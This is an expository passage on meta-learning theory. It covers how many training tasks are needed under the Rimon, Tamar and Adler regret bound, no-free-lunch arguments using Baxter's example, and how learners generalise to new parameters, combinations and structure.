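Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, asked how many training tasks an agent needs to come close to the best possible strategy for a task distribution. They describe each task by d numbers, such as the position of a goal or the strength of friction. Their method has two steps:

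1. Place a small bell-shaped curve around each of the n training tasks and add the curves up, which gives an estimate of the task distribution.
2. Find the best strategy for tasks drawn from this estimate.

The regret is the extra cost of this strategy compared with the best one for the true distribution. With probability at least 1 − 1/n,

regret ≤ constant × T × (log n / n)^(α / (2α + d))

where T is the number of steps per task and α, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the distribution is. For α = 1, and ignoring the logarithm and the constant, reducing the last factor to ε takes (1/ε)^(d + 2) tasks:

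| Numbers that vary between tasks | Tasks for ε = 0.1 | Tasks for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 10 million | 1.3 billion |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 4,100 trillion |

The number of training tasks needed rises so fast because they have to cover the whole space of possible tasks. Ten evenly spaced values cover one dimension to within a tenth of its range. Two dimensions need a grid of 100 points, and ten dimensions need ten billion. If the learner assumes only that the distribution is smooth, it gets little information from a training task except about tasks close to it.

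An earlier analysis by Tamar and colleagues avoids this dependence on d, but in general its bound grows exponentially with the number of steps per task, because the number of possible histories also grows exponentially.

Tasks often vary in fewer ways than their full description suggests. Fully describing a small world with ten states, five actions and two possible costs takes 600 numbers, but if such worlds differ mainly in one or two respects, those respects determine how many training tasks are needed. Rimon and colleagues prove a version of their bound that replaces d with the smaller number of directions in which the tasks mainly vary and adds an error term for finding those directions.

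In one experiment, agents had to find a hidden goal on a half-circle, where only the goal's angle varied. A standard meta-reinforcement learning agent trained on 40 goals did almost as well as possible on 50 new ones. With 20 or 30 training goals, the agent did better if it also practised on imagined tasks drawn from the estimated task distribution. Both versions failed with ten goals.

The bound shows how many tasks are enough for this method, but other methods may need far fewer. In the regression experiments, the threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 65,000 when the number of hidden values rose from 8 to 32. A learner that had to cover the space of possible lists of hidden values would have needed vastly more. The transformer did not need this coverage because ridge regression is one procedure that works for every list, including those the network has never seen.

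Exponential growth is therefore a problem mainly when the solutions to different tasks have little in common. It also matters less for developers who can generate tasks with a program, as with TabPFN and XLand, than for those who have to collect each one in a real kitchen or hospital.

### Why no learner can be fast on everything

Baxter's small experiment had 385 possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no. Each way of assigning the answers is a possible task, so there are 2^385 tasks. If a learner sees ten of the inputs with their answers, those answers can form only 2^10 = 1,024 patterns. The learner can therefore reach at most 1,024 different conclusions, and be exactly right about at most that many tasks.

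It can't do well on average over all of them either. Whatever the ten answers are, half of the remaining possibilities give "yes" for the next input and half give "no". Averaged over every possible task, each learner is right about unseen inputs exactly half the time, so any advantage on some tasks comes with an equal disadvantage on others. David Wolpert and others proved general versions of this, known as no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s.

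This doesn't rule out general learners, because the average gives every task the same weight, and almost all of the 2^385 tasks are lists of answers with no pattern. Nobody needs to learn most of them. In Baxter's experiment, the answer depended only on the number of ones, which leaves 16 possible tasks. A learner that knows this needs four well-chosen examples, one for each number of ones.

A learner can also be much broader than this without needing many more examples. Suppose it considers 2^100 functions, about the number of computer programs 100 bits long, and predicts each answer by majority vote among the functions that have been right so far. Each time the vote is wrong, the learner rules out at least half of the remaining functions, so it makes at most 100 mistakes. Doubling the number of functions adds at most one mistake. However, no computer can take a vote among 2^100 programs.

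When many tasks involve the same physics, objects and kinds of cause, a broad learner can therefore quickly learn most tasks people care about. It still needs assumptions, and so does the outer loop that produces it. Baxter notes that if the only available hypothesis space contains every possible function, training on many tasks can't improve the learner. He argues that choosing a suitable family of spaces is often much easier than choosing the right space. For example, a designer can assume that useful features exist and let training find them.

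The image experiments include one apparent exception. The meta-trained transformer was 100% accurate on random images with random labels. But each task had only ten such images, which kept recurring in the sequence, so the network only had to remember their labels and could not have predicted the label of an eleventh image.

### Three kinds of new task

A task can be new because some numbers have changed, because familiar parts occur in a new combination, or because it contains something that no training task had.

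The evidence that learners can handle new tasks is strongest when the new parameters fall within the range covered in training. The regression transformer handled new lists of hidden numbers as well as ridge regression did, and an agent trained on 40 goals on a half-circle could find other goals there. Outside the training range, a learner can no longer fill gaps between known tasks, and its behavior depends on the method it has learned, as with the agent that searched the wrong half-circle. Nakhaei and colleagues therefore test their robots separately on ten tasks within the training range and ten beyond it. Averaging the two groups could hide a failure outside the range.

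**New combinations** of known parts can be easier to handle than their number suggests. With 1,000 rules and four rules in a chain, there are a trillion chains, and no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them. But a learner that can work out each rule separately needs only enough practice with the 1,000 rules. The Adaptive Agent's success on held-out puzzles and the causal-reasoning agents' success on held-out link patterns support this, although training had made the typical ways of combining the parts familiar in both cases. The Adaptive Agent failed on Spacer Tool, the puzzle that called for a pushing tool, which suggests that an unfamiliar way of combining parts is much harder.

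Results are much less consistent when test tasks have **new structure**. Agents did badly on new types of goal in the grid version of XLand, and METTA often succeeded on new robot skills while MetaBFM failed. Neither Baxter's theorem nor the bound by Rimon and colleagues guarantees anything in this case, because both assume that training and test tasks come from the same distribution.

Whether a task has new structure also depends on what the learner has seen elsewhere. Kirsch and colleagues gave their transformer image features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They still did all the meta-training on MNIST, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 100 examples rose from 19% to about 45%. The system as a whole had already learned from photographs, so it only had to learn the classes and their labels.
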